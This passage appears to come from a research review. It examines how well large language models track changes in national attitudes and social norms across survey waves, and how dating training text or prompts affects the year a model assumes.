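The filter makes the models look somewhat more accurate. Llama-3.3-70B is accurate for both years in 65% of stable pairs with the filter and 49% without it. In both cases, accuracy declines from stable pairs to those with a very strong change. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate of the six models in every row, but it got both years right in fewer than a fifth of the pairs with a very strong change.

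Arithmetic explains part of this decline. If a model gives the same answer for both years, that answer can be within 0.10 of both surveys only if the surveys are no more than 0.20 apart, so an unchanging answer fails almost automatically in the bottom row. When Saha and colleagues used each model's undated answer for both years, it never succeeded there. The models' dated answers sometimes did, so they must contain some information about change.

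For stable and moderate pairs, however, repeating the undated answer worked better than having the models answer for each year. This comparison is slightly biased toward the undated answers, because the filter had kept the questions on which they did well.

The models seem to have one fairly fixed estimate of each country's opinion on a question, which may resemble either period. Among all pairs with at least a moderate change, a model's predictions for the two years were both closer to the older survey in 38% to 42% of cases and both closer to the newer one in 41% to 45%. Each prediction was closer to the survey from its own year in only 9% to 15%. If the models had simply reflected older opinion, both predictions would nearly always have been closer to the older survey. When a model was accurate for just one of the two years, that year was more often the newer one.

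### How much of the change the models capture

Llama-3.3-70B made a different error in each of four countries when predicting how opinion on the importance of religion had changed. It predicted a change in the right direction but too small for the United States, no change for Australia, a change in the wrong direction for India, and too large a change for South Korea.

Across the benchmark, the models underestimated large changes the most. When a model gave different answers for the two years and the real change was very strong, its median predicted change was between 26% and 40% of the real one, depending on the model. The average Bangladeshi answer moved by three quarters of a step, so a model that captured 30% of that change would predict a move of less than a quarter of a step. GPT-5.4 gave identical answers for both years less often than the other models, but its median for very strong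 changes was the lowest, at 26%.

This measure ignores direction, so the higher figures for moderate changes overstate how well the models did. Saha and colleagues also compared the direction of predicted and real changes on a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The median was between 0.84 and 0.92 for very strong changes but only between 0.21 and 0.50 for moderate ones. So even when models predicted about the right amount of movement for a moderate change, much of it didn't match the direction of the real change.

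The models also predicted changes that had not happened. In 30% to 36% of stable pairs, their answers for the two years differed by more than 0.03. A small predicted shift is therefore weak evidence that a norm changed. A large predicted shift is more likely to be in the right direction, but it is probably smaller than the actual change.

### Answers without a year

Most people who ask for advice don't mention the year, so the undated answers probably best reflect ordinary use. Saha and colleagues found that these answers were closest to the newest survey in only 46% to 48% of cases, to the oldest in about 37%, and to one in between in about 16%.

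Llama-3.3-70B's undated answers matched the newest survey only slightly more often than random picks would. Where the model had exactly two surveys to match, its answer was closer to the newer one 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. With three or more surveys, it matched the newest 36% of the time, against 31% by chance. These figures are too close to chance to show that models usually describe an earlier period, or to give a useful estimate of the model's lag in years.

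Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, reached a more encouraging result. They compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with three rounds of the World Values Survey on 75 shared questions and found that both models matched the latest round best. They suggest this is because present-day people judge models' answers during training, and because recent text is easier to obtain.

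The two results are compatible. An average over many questions can reveal a small lean that is hard to see when each question is counted as matching one survey. Liu and colleagues also limited the comparison to countries that the models represented relatively well, apparently based on the latest round, which may have favoured that round. Even if models are closest to recent opinion on average, they can be decades behind on a particular question.

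### Naming the year

Adding a year to the prompt made little difference on average. Depending on the model, it brought between 20% and 44% of answers closer to the right survey and moved a similar share further away. Many answers didn't change. For the newer year, GPT-4o, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and DeepSeek-V3 gave exactly the same answer with and without the date at least half the time.

Naming the older year reduced the error by 0.03 to 0.05 when opinion had changed very strongly, a small gain given that the surveys themselves were at least 0.20 apart. Naming the newer year gave almost no benefit, whatever the size of the change. Users therefore can't expect to get current attitudes just by adding the current year to a question. This may be partly because writers rarely say when the attitudes they describe were current.

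The average effect of naming a year also depends on the filter. For Llama-3.3-70B, naming the older year increased the average error by 0.013 when Saha and colleagues kept half of the question-and-country combinations, by 0.008 when they kept three quarters, and by almost nothing when they kept them all. The filter selects questions on which the undated answer was already good, so any change to that answer is likely to look harmful. The larger errors therefore don't show that naming a year makes models worse.

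In a check on 300 pairs, rewording the instructions also moved Llama-3.3-70B's predictions by an average of 0.06 to 0.07, as much as many of the moderate changes in real opinion. The main patterns remained, but a prediction about one norm in one country could easily have been different with other wording.

### Family life, democracy and inequality

The results vary considerably by topic. The next table averages them across models for pairs with a strong or very strong change. The first two topics come from the International Social Survey Programme and the last two from the World Values Survey.

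| Topic | Accurate for both years |
|---|---|
| Family | 40% |
| Social inequality | 20% |
| Gender roles and family | 30% |
| Democracy and political engagement | 17% |

The models predicted the right direction of change for 94% of the family pairs from the International Social Survey Programme. For social inequality, democracy and work, the figure was only 45% to 52%. The models also gave identical answers for both years much more often on these three topics than on family. Family attitudes had the largest average change of any topic in that survey, so smaller changes don't explain why the models did better on them.

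Where opinion on democracy was stable, the models were accurate for both years in 71% of pairs, the second-best result among the World Values Survey topics. General ignorance of politics therefore doesn't explain why they failed to follow changes in that opinion either.

Saha and colleagues don't establish why family questions are easier for models. It may be because attitudes to family life have become more permissive in many countries, so a model can often predict the direction of change from the general trend. Attitudes to democracy may depend more on events in each country. If that explanation is right, models that score well on family questions would not do as well at predicting a reversal like the American one since 2022.

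The topic results are relatively encouraging for social norms, because questions about family and gender roles are closer to rules of conduct than questions about government are. But an error rate of 60% or more on large changes is still high.

The models also tracked changes in opinion better in some regions than in others. On World Values Survey questions where opinion was stable, they were accurate for both years in 71% to 73% of pairs in Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. Where opinion had changed strongly or very strongly, accuracy fell to 35% for Western countries, 19% for sub-Saharan Africa, and 16% for the Middle East and North Africa. It was also 16% for South and Southeast Asia. A developer who tested a model only on stable attitudes could miss this regional difference. The gap was much smaller on questions from the International Social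 Survey Programme, but that survey had too few pairs from Africa and the Middle East for a proper comparison.

### Change before the cutoff

National distributions show how many people hold each view but not who holds it, so a model could correctly predict how many Americans accept gay relationships and still be wrong about both Democrats and Republicans. The benchmark also measures only reported attitudes, not everyday customs or what people expect of one another.

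A more important limit is that its newest surveys are from 2022, before any of the models' published training cutoffs. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page gives a cutoff of 1 October 2023, Google Cloud's *Llama 3.3 70B* page gives December 2023, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* page gives 31 August 2025. The other three models, which have no published cutoff, came out in late 2024 or later.

These errors differ from the one about the German chancellor, where the model's training text ended before the office changed hands. Text from both periods was available when developers trained these models, probably including reports of some of the surveys, but the models still failed to keep the periods apart. Collecting newer text may not be enough to keep a model current on norms if training blends that text with everything older. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, which follows whole countries instead of single questions,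 also found that models capture only part of the change within their training period.

A comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 offers a little support for this concern, though the models differ in many ways besides their cutoffs. GPT-5.4's cutoff is almost two years later, but its undated answers were closest to the newest survey in 45.9% of cases, compared with 47.3% for GPT-4o. Both cutoffs fall after the last survey, so the comparison can't show how well either model describes opinion in 2024 or 2025.

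The benchmark also cannot measure how quickly a model falls behind after its cutoff. That requires surveys from later years, which the next round of the World Values Survey should provide. According to World Values Survey (2025), interviews began in Canada and Thailand in early 2024, and the organisation planned to continue through 2026 in more than 80 countries, including Bangladesh and the United States. The results had not been released when Saha and colleagues completed their study. Once they are, researchers could compare them with the predictions of GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, whose training text ended before the interviews began.

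## Testing whether models follow a country's change over decades

A model that misses a change on one survey question might still follow a country's overall direction. To test this, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp combined ten questions into a single position for each country and tracked it through two decades of the World Values Survey. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (September 2026), they report that four models placed most countries fairly close to their latest surveyed position but reproduced only part of their movement over that period.

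### Putting a country on a map

The positions are points on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which social scientists use to compare national values. One axis runs from traditional to secular values and draws on questions about God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority and the qualities people want in children. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. This second axis draws on questions about homosexuality, trust, happiness, petitions and national goals. Only some of the questions on the two axes concern social norms; whether homosexuality is justifiable does, for example, but how happy people are does not.

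To combine such different questions, Daryani and colleagues expressed each country's average answer in standard deviations from the average respondent, then averaged these scores for each axis. On the ten-point question about homosexuality, one standard deviation is 3.2 points. If a country's average rises by 1.6 points and nothing else changes, the country moves half a standard deviation on that question and 0.1 on the self-expression axis, which averages five questions. The average country lies 0.40 from the centre of the map.

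The sample consists of 40 countries that took part in the last of the four survey rounds, or waves, between about 1999 and 2023 and in at least two of the earlier three. Fourteen took part in all four.

The researchers asked GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash to estimate what share of people would choose each answer, and averaged ten attempts. One prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", a second named the country, and a third named the country and the year of a survey. The first prompt gives a baseline, and the second shows how a model describes a country when given no date. Comparing answers to the third prompt for different years shows how much the model's estimates for that country change over time.

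### Near the latest survey on average

When the country was not named, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 away from its latest position, which is worse than placing every country at the centre of the map. Naming the country cut the average distance to between 0.15 and 0.24. Averaged over the four models, the error ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan were also among the five countries with the largest errors, although there is plenty of online text in their languages.

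The next table gives the main results. The lag is the number of years between a country's latest survey and the survey that best matched the model's undated answer. The lag is calculated for the 36 countries that shifted appreciably. The share of change is calculated for ten countries that shifted fairly steadily in one direction.

| Model | Average distance from latest survey | Countries closest to latest survey | Average lag | Median share of real change | Reversals reproduced |
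|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.15 | 20 of 36 | 4.5 years | 56% | 1 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.18 | 13 of 36 | 7.0 years | 45% | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.19 | 15 of 36 | 6.0 years | 58% | 2 of 6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.24 | 21 of 36 | 4.7 years | 68% | 0 of 6 |

On average across countries, every model's undated answers were closest to the latest survey wave. But Claude's answer was closest to an earlier wave in 23 of the 36 countries, and GPT-5.5's was in 21.

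A model's answers can be closest on average to the latest survey wave even if they lag for most countries. Suppose its answer for one country is 0.05 from the latest wave and 0.25 from the previous one, while its answers for two others are each 0.20 from the latest wave and 0.175 from the previous one. The average distance is 0.15 for the latest wave and 0.20 for the previous one, because the large difference in the first country outweighs the small differences in the other two, where the answers are closer to the previous wave. Claude's average distances were nearly equal, at 0.180 for the latest wave and 0.184 for the one before.

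The lags in the table probably overstate how outdated the models are. A lag cannot be negative, because there is no later survey for an answer to match. If a model were current but imprecise, some of its answers would fall closer to an older survey by accident, and no negative lags would offset them. The models are imprecise enough for this to matter, because at least twelve of the 40 countries moved less than 0.15 per decade, which is less than the average error of even the most accurate model.

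Judging by the dates of the surveys, picking one of each country's surveys at random would give an average lag of about eight years and select the latest survey 30% of the time. Gemini and Qwen did clearly better than chance, but Claude, which had an average lag of seven years and matched the latest survey 36% of the time, did not. Claude's answers are therefore only loosely tied to any particular survey wave, and its lag doesn't mean that it describes every country as it was seven years before the latest survey.

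Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt barely changed these distances. The average improvement ranged from −0.005 for Claude to 0.009 for GPT-5.5. This is a weak test of whether models can use dates, since "Argentina" and "Argentina in 2017" both refer to roughly the recent past, but the result fits Saha and colleagues' finding that naming a recent year hardly helps. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) tested models on annual surveys of cybersecurity staff and likewise found that the models' answers stayed stable while the survey results changed from year to year.

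### How far and when the models move a country

Daryani and colleagues measured change by comparing the straight-line distance between a country's first and last surveyed positions with the distance between the model's answers for the same two years. In the ten countries with a clear direction of change, including Germany, Canada and Turkey, the typical movement in the model's answers was 45% to 68% of the country's. Saha and colleagues also found that models underestimate large changes, so the problem appears both in single questions and in combinations of questions.

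For all 36 countries that moved, the median share was higher, at 61% to 90%. That figure is harder to interpret because a country that changes direction can end up near its starting point, and then even a small movement by the model looks like a large share of the total. In a quarter of all cases, the models moved the country at least 23% too far.

Models also overstated change in countries that had changed little. Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus moved by a median of 0.097 between their first and last surveys, but the models showed them moving by 0.113 to 0.170. With only four such countries, this is suggestive at most.

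The models usually got the direction of change about right, but nearly every country in the sample moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could score well by moving them all the same way. Daryani and colleagues therefore tested whether the models had learned when each country changed.

Suppose a country became less religious between 2005 and 2012 and more tolerant between 2012 and 2018. A model that had learned this history would show those two changes in that order. The researchers scored how closely the direction of each change in the model matched the real change in the same period. A score of 1 meant the same direction, 0 a right angle, and −1 the opposite direction. They then shuffled the model's changes between periods and scored them again. If a model has learned only the general trend, shuffling should make little difference.

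The correct order scored 0.12 higher than the shuffled order for Gemini and 0.09 higher for Claude, though Claude's result only just exceeded what chance could explain. GPT-5.5 and Qwen showed no clear difference. The test is weak because most countries had only three surveys, which left only two steps to swap. In the 14 countries with four surveys, the differences were larger, at 0.20 for Gemini, 0.16 for Claude and 0.10 for GPT-5.5, but Qwen still showed none. Qwen had captured the largest share of the change in the ten steady countries, so a model can produce a realistic amount of change without getting the timing right.

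The shuffling test compares only directions, so if a country moves slowly and then quickly along a straight line, the model's steps get the same score in either order. The test can detect whether a model knows the timing of changes only where a country's path bends.

### Countries that turned back

A country's path bends most sharply when it reverses direction, as American opinion on gay relationships has done since 2022. Daryani and colleagues identified six countries that had clearly doubled back on the map: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. They checked that sampling error couldn't explain the reversals, then confirmed them with a separately constructed index of values. They left out Vietnam, which had also appeared to double back, because its path was almost straight on the other index.

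A path that continues straight ahead has a turn of 0 degrees, and one that doubles back exactly has a turn of 180. The six real turns measured between 129 and 169 degrees. A model reproduced a reversal if its path turned by at least 120 degrees at the same survey and covered at least half the real distance on either side of the turn.

The models managed this in four of 24 cases: Claude and GPT-5.5 for Japan, GPT-5.5 for Indonesia and Gemini for Jordan. In three other cases, the model turned sharply enough but moved too little. For Zimbabwe, Claude turned by 150 degrees, close to the real 146, but covered only 19% of the distance, which would hardly affect what the model says about Zimbabwe.

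Even the seven sharp turns are not strong evidence that the models knew about the reversals. If the models had moved in a random direction at every step, about eight of the 24 turns would have been that sharp. Six countries are also too few to show what makes a reversal easier to learn, and Daryani and colleagues saw no pattern in the four successes.

### Being behind and being wrong in another way

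Qwen was the least accurate model in the table, yet its answers were closest to the latest survey in more countries than any other model's, so its errors must come largely from something other than lag.

One source is a constant slant, meaning an error in the same direction whatever the year. Qwen placed countries 0.12 too far towards self-expression values on average, GPT-5.5 0.09 and Claude 0.04, while Gemini showed no such error. A lag would mostly have placed countries too far towards survival values instead, because most of them had been moving towards self-expression.

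The results on the other axis are less clear. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 placed countries about 0.05 too far towards traditional values. Lag could cause this error, but so could a small slant towards those values. Qwen placed countries 0.07 too far towards secular values.

Countries that have hardly changed help separate the two errors, because outdated information about them is still nearly right. Russia's path between 2006 and 2017 was only about 0.13 long, so a model that placed it at any of its earlier surveyed positions would be off by no more than that, but Qwen was off by 0.18.

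A slant can also look like a lag. A model could have current information about every country but always answer 0.1 too far towards self-expression. For a country that has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, it would answer 0.4, which is closest to the latest survey. For a country that has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2, it would answer 0.3, which matches the old survey, so the model would appear to lag on that country. Newer training text could correct a real lag, but it would not necessarily remove the slant.

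Errors can also cancel within an axis. Across all their answers, the models rated abortion as more justifiable than survey respondents did (4.1 against 3.2 on the ten-point scale), an error towards secular values. They also estimated that 35% of people would name independence as an important quality in a child, against 50% in the surveys, an error towards traditional values. The two errors are almost equal in standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the averages may not weight countries in the same way, but it shows that a model can place a country correctly on the axis while misjudging particular norms.

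Other evidence supports a slant towards self-expression. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) gave twelve models the same kind of questions and asked them to answer as an average human being, without naming a country. The models came from developers in the United States, Europe, China and Saudi Arabia. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map, and the other ten were in its self-expression half.

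The size of the slant is less certain than its direction. Nguyen and Ahmad found that changing a prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative could move a model as far as some countries are from each other. The shift was largest for Mistral-7B, a small older model, but both tones tended to push models further towards self-expression.

Daryani and colleagues used a single prompt wording. They justify this partly with a check by Liu and colleagues, who changed the examples in their prompts and the order of the answers, and got country scores that correlated above 0.96 with the originals. But a correlation stays high if new wording raises or lowers every country's score by the same amount, so the check is weak evidence against a slant that affects all countries alike.

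### Whether human feedback keeps norms recent

Liu and colleagues suggest that present-day judges keep models close to contemporary opinion. If they are right, preference data would keep norms recent even when most of the training text is old. But they didn't test this suggestion or their other one, about the supply of recent text.

The result is also uncertain because it rests on only six countries for GPT-5 and seven for DeepSeek-R1, and these were selected partly for a good fit in the latest wave. Liu and colleagues also found that the models' fit varied less between countries in that wave. They took this as further evidence for the influence of present-day judges, but the selection could have caused that too.

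A slant could also explain why a model matches later surveys better than earlier ones. If many countries are moving towards self-expression values and the model leans that way regardless of the date, it will tend to appear up to date without having learned anything recent.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of how human feedback affects a model's values, although it didn't test how recent those values were. The researchers trained small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, pausing at intervals to ask them 550 questions on contested topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

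Instruction tuning had the larger effect. Training one Llama model on a collection of real chatbot conversations raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on a different collection made it more supportive of immigration instead.

Training on two popular sets of preference data usually changed the models' positions much less. One training method still raised support on climate questions by 27 points, so Bhatia and colleagues' description of the effect as minimal is a little too strong. They think the effect was generally small because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values and differed mainly in length, tone or style. When they created pairs of answers that took opposite sides, some training methods changed the models' positions considerably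 more.

People's judgements can therefore update a norm only if the answers they compare differ on it. If two draft replies to a wedding invitation both assume that the guest will bring a spouse of the opposite sex, choosing the more polite one teaches the model nothing about that assumption. Some of the data also came from AI models rather than people. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in the chatbot conversations, and an AI model scored one of the two sets of preference data. Companies may well have better data than these public collections, but the idea that feedback keeps norms current is still a hypothesis.

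### How old the latest survey is

All these comparisons measure distance from the latest survey rather than from the present. According to European Values Study's *new dataset versions*, the World Values Survey's final update to its seventh wave, in April 2024, added 2023 interviews from India. Most of the other countries in Daryani and colleagues' sample have older data. The last American interviews were in 2017, so a model that matched them perfectly would have had no measured lag in September 2026 while describing nine-year-old attitudes.

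The gap could also make a model look worse than it is. If a country has changed since its last survey, a model that correctly describes the country as it is today will seem wrong. Some of the apparent slant towards self-expression might reflect real change that no survey has yet recorded.

Results from the prompts that named the survey year give some reason to doubt this. When Daryani and colleagues asked about the year of the latest survey rather than the present, the error towards self-expression shrank only from 0.12 to 0.09 for Qwen and from 0.09 to 0.07 for GPT-5.5, and it grew slightly for Claude. If the models had been describing change since that survey, naming its year should have removed most of the error. But the models respond so weakly to dates in general that only newer surveys can settle the question.

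## Dates in training text and in prompts

If training mixes older and newer text, developers can tell the model when each document appeared. Researchers have tried this for facts, with some success. It would probably work less well for norms, because a document's date is a better guide to when its facts were true than to when its norms were current. Putting a date in the prompt easily changes the year a model gives when asked, but it may not change habits the model learned in pre-training.

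### Training on text labelled with its year

In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) trained a small Google model called T5 on nine million news articles from 2010 to 2018. They hid names and dates in the sentences, and the model learned to fill them in. They gave one version of the model only the sentence, and gave another the sentence plus a label with the article's publication year, such as "year: 2014".

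The label was meant to correct what the researchers call averaging. Some articles say that the basketball player LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and others that he plays for the Lakers, and without dates nothing shows that each was true at a different time. The unlabelled model often gave whichever answer was more prominent over the whole period. When asked which office Theresa May held in 2014, it answered prime minister, which she became only in 2016, while the labelled model correctly answered home secretary.

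The gain was modest. On a test of changing facts such as jobs and sports teams, the labelled model scored 29.6 out of 100 for the years it had trained on, and the unlabelled model scored 28.1. On questions about the following two years, they scored 22.2 and 19.8. No model predicted the changes in those two years, but the labelled model was better at keeping answers that were still true.

Labels made a bigger difference when the models were updated. Dhingra and colleagues continued training both models on a mixture of new articles from 2019 and older ones. With a thirtieth as many training steps, the labelled model matched one retrained from scratch. It also kept its older facts, while the unlabelled model lost some of them. Later work has also mostly dealt with facts. *TiMoE* (2025) trains a separate component on the text of each period, mainly to handle facts that change. *TIME* (2026) observes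 that research on time in language models still mainly concerns dated facts and the order of events.

### Why a year suits facts better than norms

Even for facts, a publication date is only a rough guide to the time a sentence describes, since articles also discuss the past and the future. In Dhingra and colleagues' news collection, 2.1% of sentences named the year the article appeared. For nearly all the others, using the publication year as a label meant assuming that the sentence described that year.

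That assumption works for facts partly because people writing in the same year agree on them. Any accurate article from 2014 that mentions May's current job gives the same job, so one dated sentence is almost enough to learn from. Norms are disputed even within a single year. In Gallup's poll, 63% of Americans accepted gay relationships in 2015 and 71% in 2022, so text from both years contains both views in different proportions. Even if writers were a random sample of the public and all stated their views plainly, it would take about 260 statements from each year for the difference to exceed its margin of error. Writers are not a random sample, so a change in who publishes could easily be mistaken for a change in what the public accepts.

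Labeling text by publication date would also misdate the manners in some fiction. In a novel published in 2022 and set in 1955, the characters follow the manners of 1955, or the author's idea of them, but the label would attach those manners to 2022.

### Old pages in new crawls

Developers often don't know when a web page was written, only when a program collected it. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed how far apart the two dates can be. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured the probability that various models assigned to the text. The month whose versions a model assigns the highest probability is its effective cutoff for Wikipedia, which may be much earlier than its training cutoff.

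RedPajama, an openly documented model, had a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 in its training data, but its effective cutoff was mid-2019. Researchers found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in that data were versions from before 2023. This happened because web crawls from 2023 still contained copies of pages dating back to 2016, and because the software for removing duplicates missed many copies that differed only slightly, sometimes only in their spacing.

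Repetition can also help developers. Models trained on a collection called the Pile matched the March 2020 version of Wikipedia, which the Pile's creators had deliberately included three times. Removing the repeats moved the effective cutoff earlier. A model apparently fits the version that appears most often in its training data, which may not be the newest.

*Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an account of this research by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), explains that the work required open models such as Ai2's own OLMo. The researchers could check which versions of a page OLMo was trained on, but could only guess for closed models. Ai2 suggests that developers retrain on fresher data or filter out old versions more strictly.

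Filtering out outdated copies works for Wikipedia because each new version of a page replaces the last, but most writing about manners has no later version. An advice column from 2003 about who should pay for a wedding stays online unchanged, so the filter would keep it. A developer could instead discard all old text, but that would also remove much history, literature and science.

The effective cutoff is less informative for text of this kind. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on New York Times articles, which accumulate instead of replacing one another, and found that the effective cutoffs matched the stated ones. This shows when a model's supply of articles ended, but not whether the last year's articles influenced the model more than earlier ones, which is what matters for a norm that has changed.

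More recent models also have uneven coverage. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4, but the model's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 out of 2 for events after February 2023, then almost to zero for events after December 2024. The first drop is partly because the model declined to answer more often. The researchers could locate these drops because each event has a date, but there is no similar series of dated questions for a norm that changed gradually.

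### Norms that nobody writes down

People seldom write down what everyone around them takes for granted. Researchers call the resulting mismatch between text and the world reporting bias. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), which takes the term from Gordon and Van Durme (2013), gives the example that text is more likely to mention a person dying than breathing, even though people breathe all the time.

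More text doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) examined the captions used to teach models to connect images with words. Only about 0.2% of the data could teach a model about relations in time, such as whether a picture shows the moments before a game, while the word "black" occurs in 3.2% of captions. But some omissions are harmless. Captions are more likely to mention a banana's color when it is green than when it is yellow, but this doesn't hurt models because they have learned "yellow" from other objects.

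Neither work is about norms, and nobody seems to have measured how often text states a norm compared with how widely people hold it. Still, it's plausible that people write more about a norm while they are arguing over it than after they have settled it. When employers began to ban smoking in offices, people debated the bans in print, but hardly anyone now writes that a colleague shouldn't light a cigarette in a meeting. If that pattern is common, training text contains more arguments about norms than statements of the norms people settled on. News about facts is different, since reporters announce a new chancellor and then keep naming him while he holds office.

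Silence is also ambiguous, because writers stop mentioning a rule both when everyone follows it and when everyone has forgotten it.

A model can learn some unstated norms indirectly. If characters in recent stories step outside to smoke, the text contains the norm even if nobody remarks on it. This resembles the yellow bananas example, where the model combines things it learned separately. How much of a norm a model can recover this way is unknown and probably varies a lot between norms.

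Writers also quote old norms in new text to reject them. An article from 2024 that mocks a 1950s guide for wives reproduces the guide's advice under a 2024 date. Text about a former chancellor usually includes a past tense or the word "former", but the only sign that a writer rejects a quoted rule may be her tone, or a comment several paragraphs later. A capable model can often work out from the context that the writer disagrees, so the quotation may not teach it the old norm. There is no good evidence on how often models miss the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues counted old copies of whole pages and did not count quotations.

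### The year a model states and the year its verbs imply

Since much of a model's training text has no reliable date, a developer might prefer to tell the trained model what year it is. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that this only partly works. The paper compared two ways of finding which year a model treats as the present.

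The researchers asked directly, using ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?" They also used verb tense as an indirect test. Given the words "In 1960 there", a model will probably continue with "was", because 1960 is in the past. The researchers tried each year in turn and compared the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". They took the first year for which the present and future forms were more probable as the model's implied current year.

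A model learns its implied year and its stated year at different stages. In 13 models that had only been pre-trained, the implied year was on average within 0.85 years of the training cutoff. OLMo 2's implied year also moved later when its pre-training switched to a second batch of text, in which the balance of tenses pointed to a later year. The stated year settled only during fine-tuning. Before that, the smaller OLMo 2 model gave very different years depending on the prompt, and afterwards it consistently gave 2023.

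Different kinds of knowledge in one model can therefore point to different dates. Llama 3.1 8B has a training cutoff of December 2023 and an implied year of 2022, but van Adrichem and colleagues got a date of May 2019 when they applied Cheng and colleagues' method to it. They also asked OLMo 2 models about 18 things that change regularly, such as the most recent Olympic host city and the latest German chancellor. Before fine-tuning, the models gave the answer current at their cutoff 4% of the time and an older one 81% of the time.

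The researchers then tried to move both years together in the smaller OLMo 2 model. They named a target year in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on data with every year shifted by a fixed amount, and edited its weights.

| Method | Year the model states | Year its verb tense implies |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the year in the prompt | Correct for 94.6% of 351 target years | Correct for 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | Within one year for all 8 targets | Correct for 1 of 8 targets |
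| Editing the stated year | Correct for all 8 targets | Wrong by 5 to 203 years |
| Editing the link between years and tenses | Wrong by 5 to 201 years | Within 6 years for all 8 targets |

The prompt was "The current year is" followed by a year between 1900 and 2250. The 94.6% comes from a version of the model that had seen such prompts during fine-tuning. Without that training, the model stated the right year about half the time. In both versions, the implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt said, so it was correct only in the few cases where the target year happened to be near the model's existing year.

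Fine-tuning failed completely for the four targets in the past. The implied year was 2020 whether the shifted data pointed to 1988 or 2017. Fine-tuning looked better for targets in the near future, which are closer to what a developer would want. Targets of 2029, 2041 and 2058 produced implied years of 2029, 2040 and 2050. But this apparent success was mostly in the one year where the balance between tenses tipped. For the 2041 and 2058 targets, the model's tense probabilities over the whole range of years fitted the target worse than even odds on past and present would have.

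Editing moved whichever of the two it targeted and left the other almost unchanged.

These were small models, and larger ones sometimes did better. The researchers repeated the prompting test on several models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. Qwen3.5-27B stated the right year every time and implied it 53.3% of the time. None of the others implied it more than 40% of the time. Size predicted the results poorly, since the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model implied the right year 1.1% of the time and the 2-billion-parameter one 36.2%. The study didn't include any of the leading commercial models.

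### Whether a date in the prompt can reach a norm

Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that associations a model learns in pre-training are harder to change later than statements it learns to produce in fine-tuning. They did not test norms, but if a model learns norms as similar associations, for example between weddings and brides who take their husband's surname, a date in the prompt may not affect those associations. The model could give the correct year, 2026, and still give advice that suits an earlier decade.

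The analogy with tense is loose, however. Inside OLMo 2, the researchers found that a small, identifiable part of its representation of a year controlled the tense, much as happens when a model recalls a fact. Norms rarely appear next to a year, so a date may affect them even less. But a model can reason about a norm before it answers, whereas it has to choose a verb immediately. Reasoning seems to help with facts, at least. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that prompts that set an earlier date worked far better for facts than for their indirect consequences, though the gap was smaller for models that reason first.

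Saha and colleagues found that naming a year in the prompt hardly improves predictions of survey answers. This is consistent with the idea that the date doesn't affect which norms a model applies. It is equally consistent with the models never having learned to tell the norms of different periods apart, in which case no wording of the prompt could help.

Experiments with historical writing are a closer comparison, because writers mostly follow a style without stating it, as people do with norms. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. They gave it the date and up to 20 sample passages, but a program trained to date prose still mostly placed the results in the twenty-first century. After fine-tuning on about two thousand passages, a smaller version of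 the model wrote prose that the program could mistake for period writing. Expert readers were harder to fool in a related test, where they had to pick the one authentic passage out of four. They chose it 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's imitation 30% of the time.

Newer models respond to dates much better. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested models on writing from 1831 to 1930 and found that GPT-6 Astra's prose seemed on average about four years too recent, compared with 79 years for GPT-4o. A date in a prompt can therefore get a strong enough model to follow habits that writers never spell out. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the verb-tense result applies to today's leading models.

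The improvement was less complete where norms were involved. Underwood and colleagues read the answers and report that the best models caricature the ways old prose departs from present-day norms, and may make female characters exaggeratedly pious. One possible cause is that modern writers mostly mention Victorian manners when they find them strange, and this later commentary affects what a model learns about the period. The researchers didn't test this. In the survey tests, models made the opposite error and understated large changes in opinion. A model told that it is 2026 might still caricature whatever it associates with the 2020s.

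The models can often pick out a better answer than they write. Given a choice between an authentic answer and one of their own weak ones, reasoning models picked the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking a model to check its advice against the norms of a stated year might therefore help more than just stating the year, though nobody has tested this for present-day norms.

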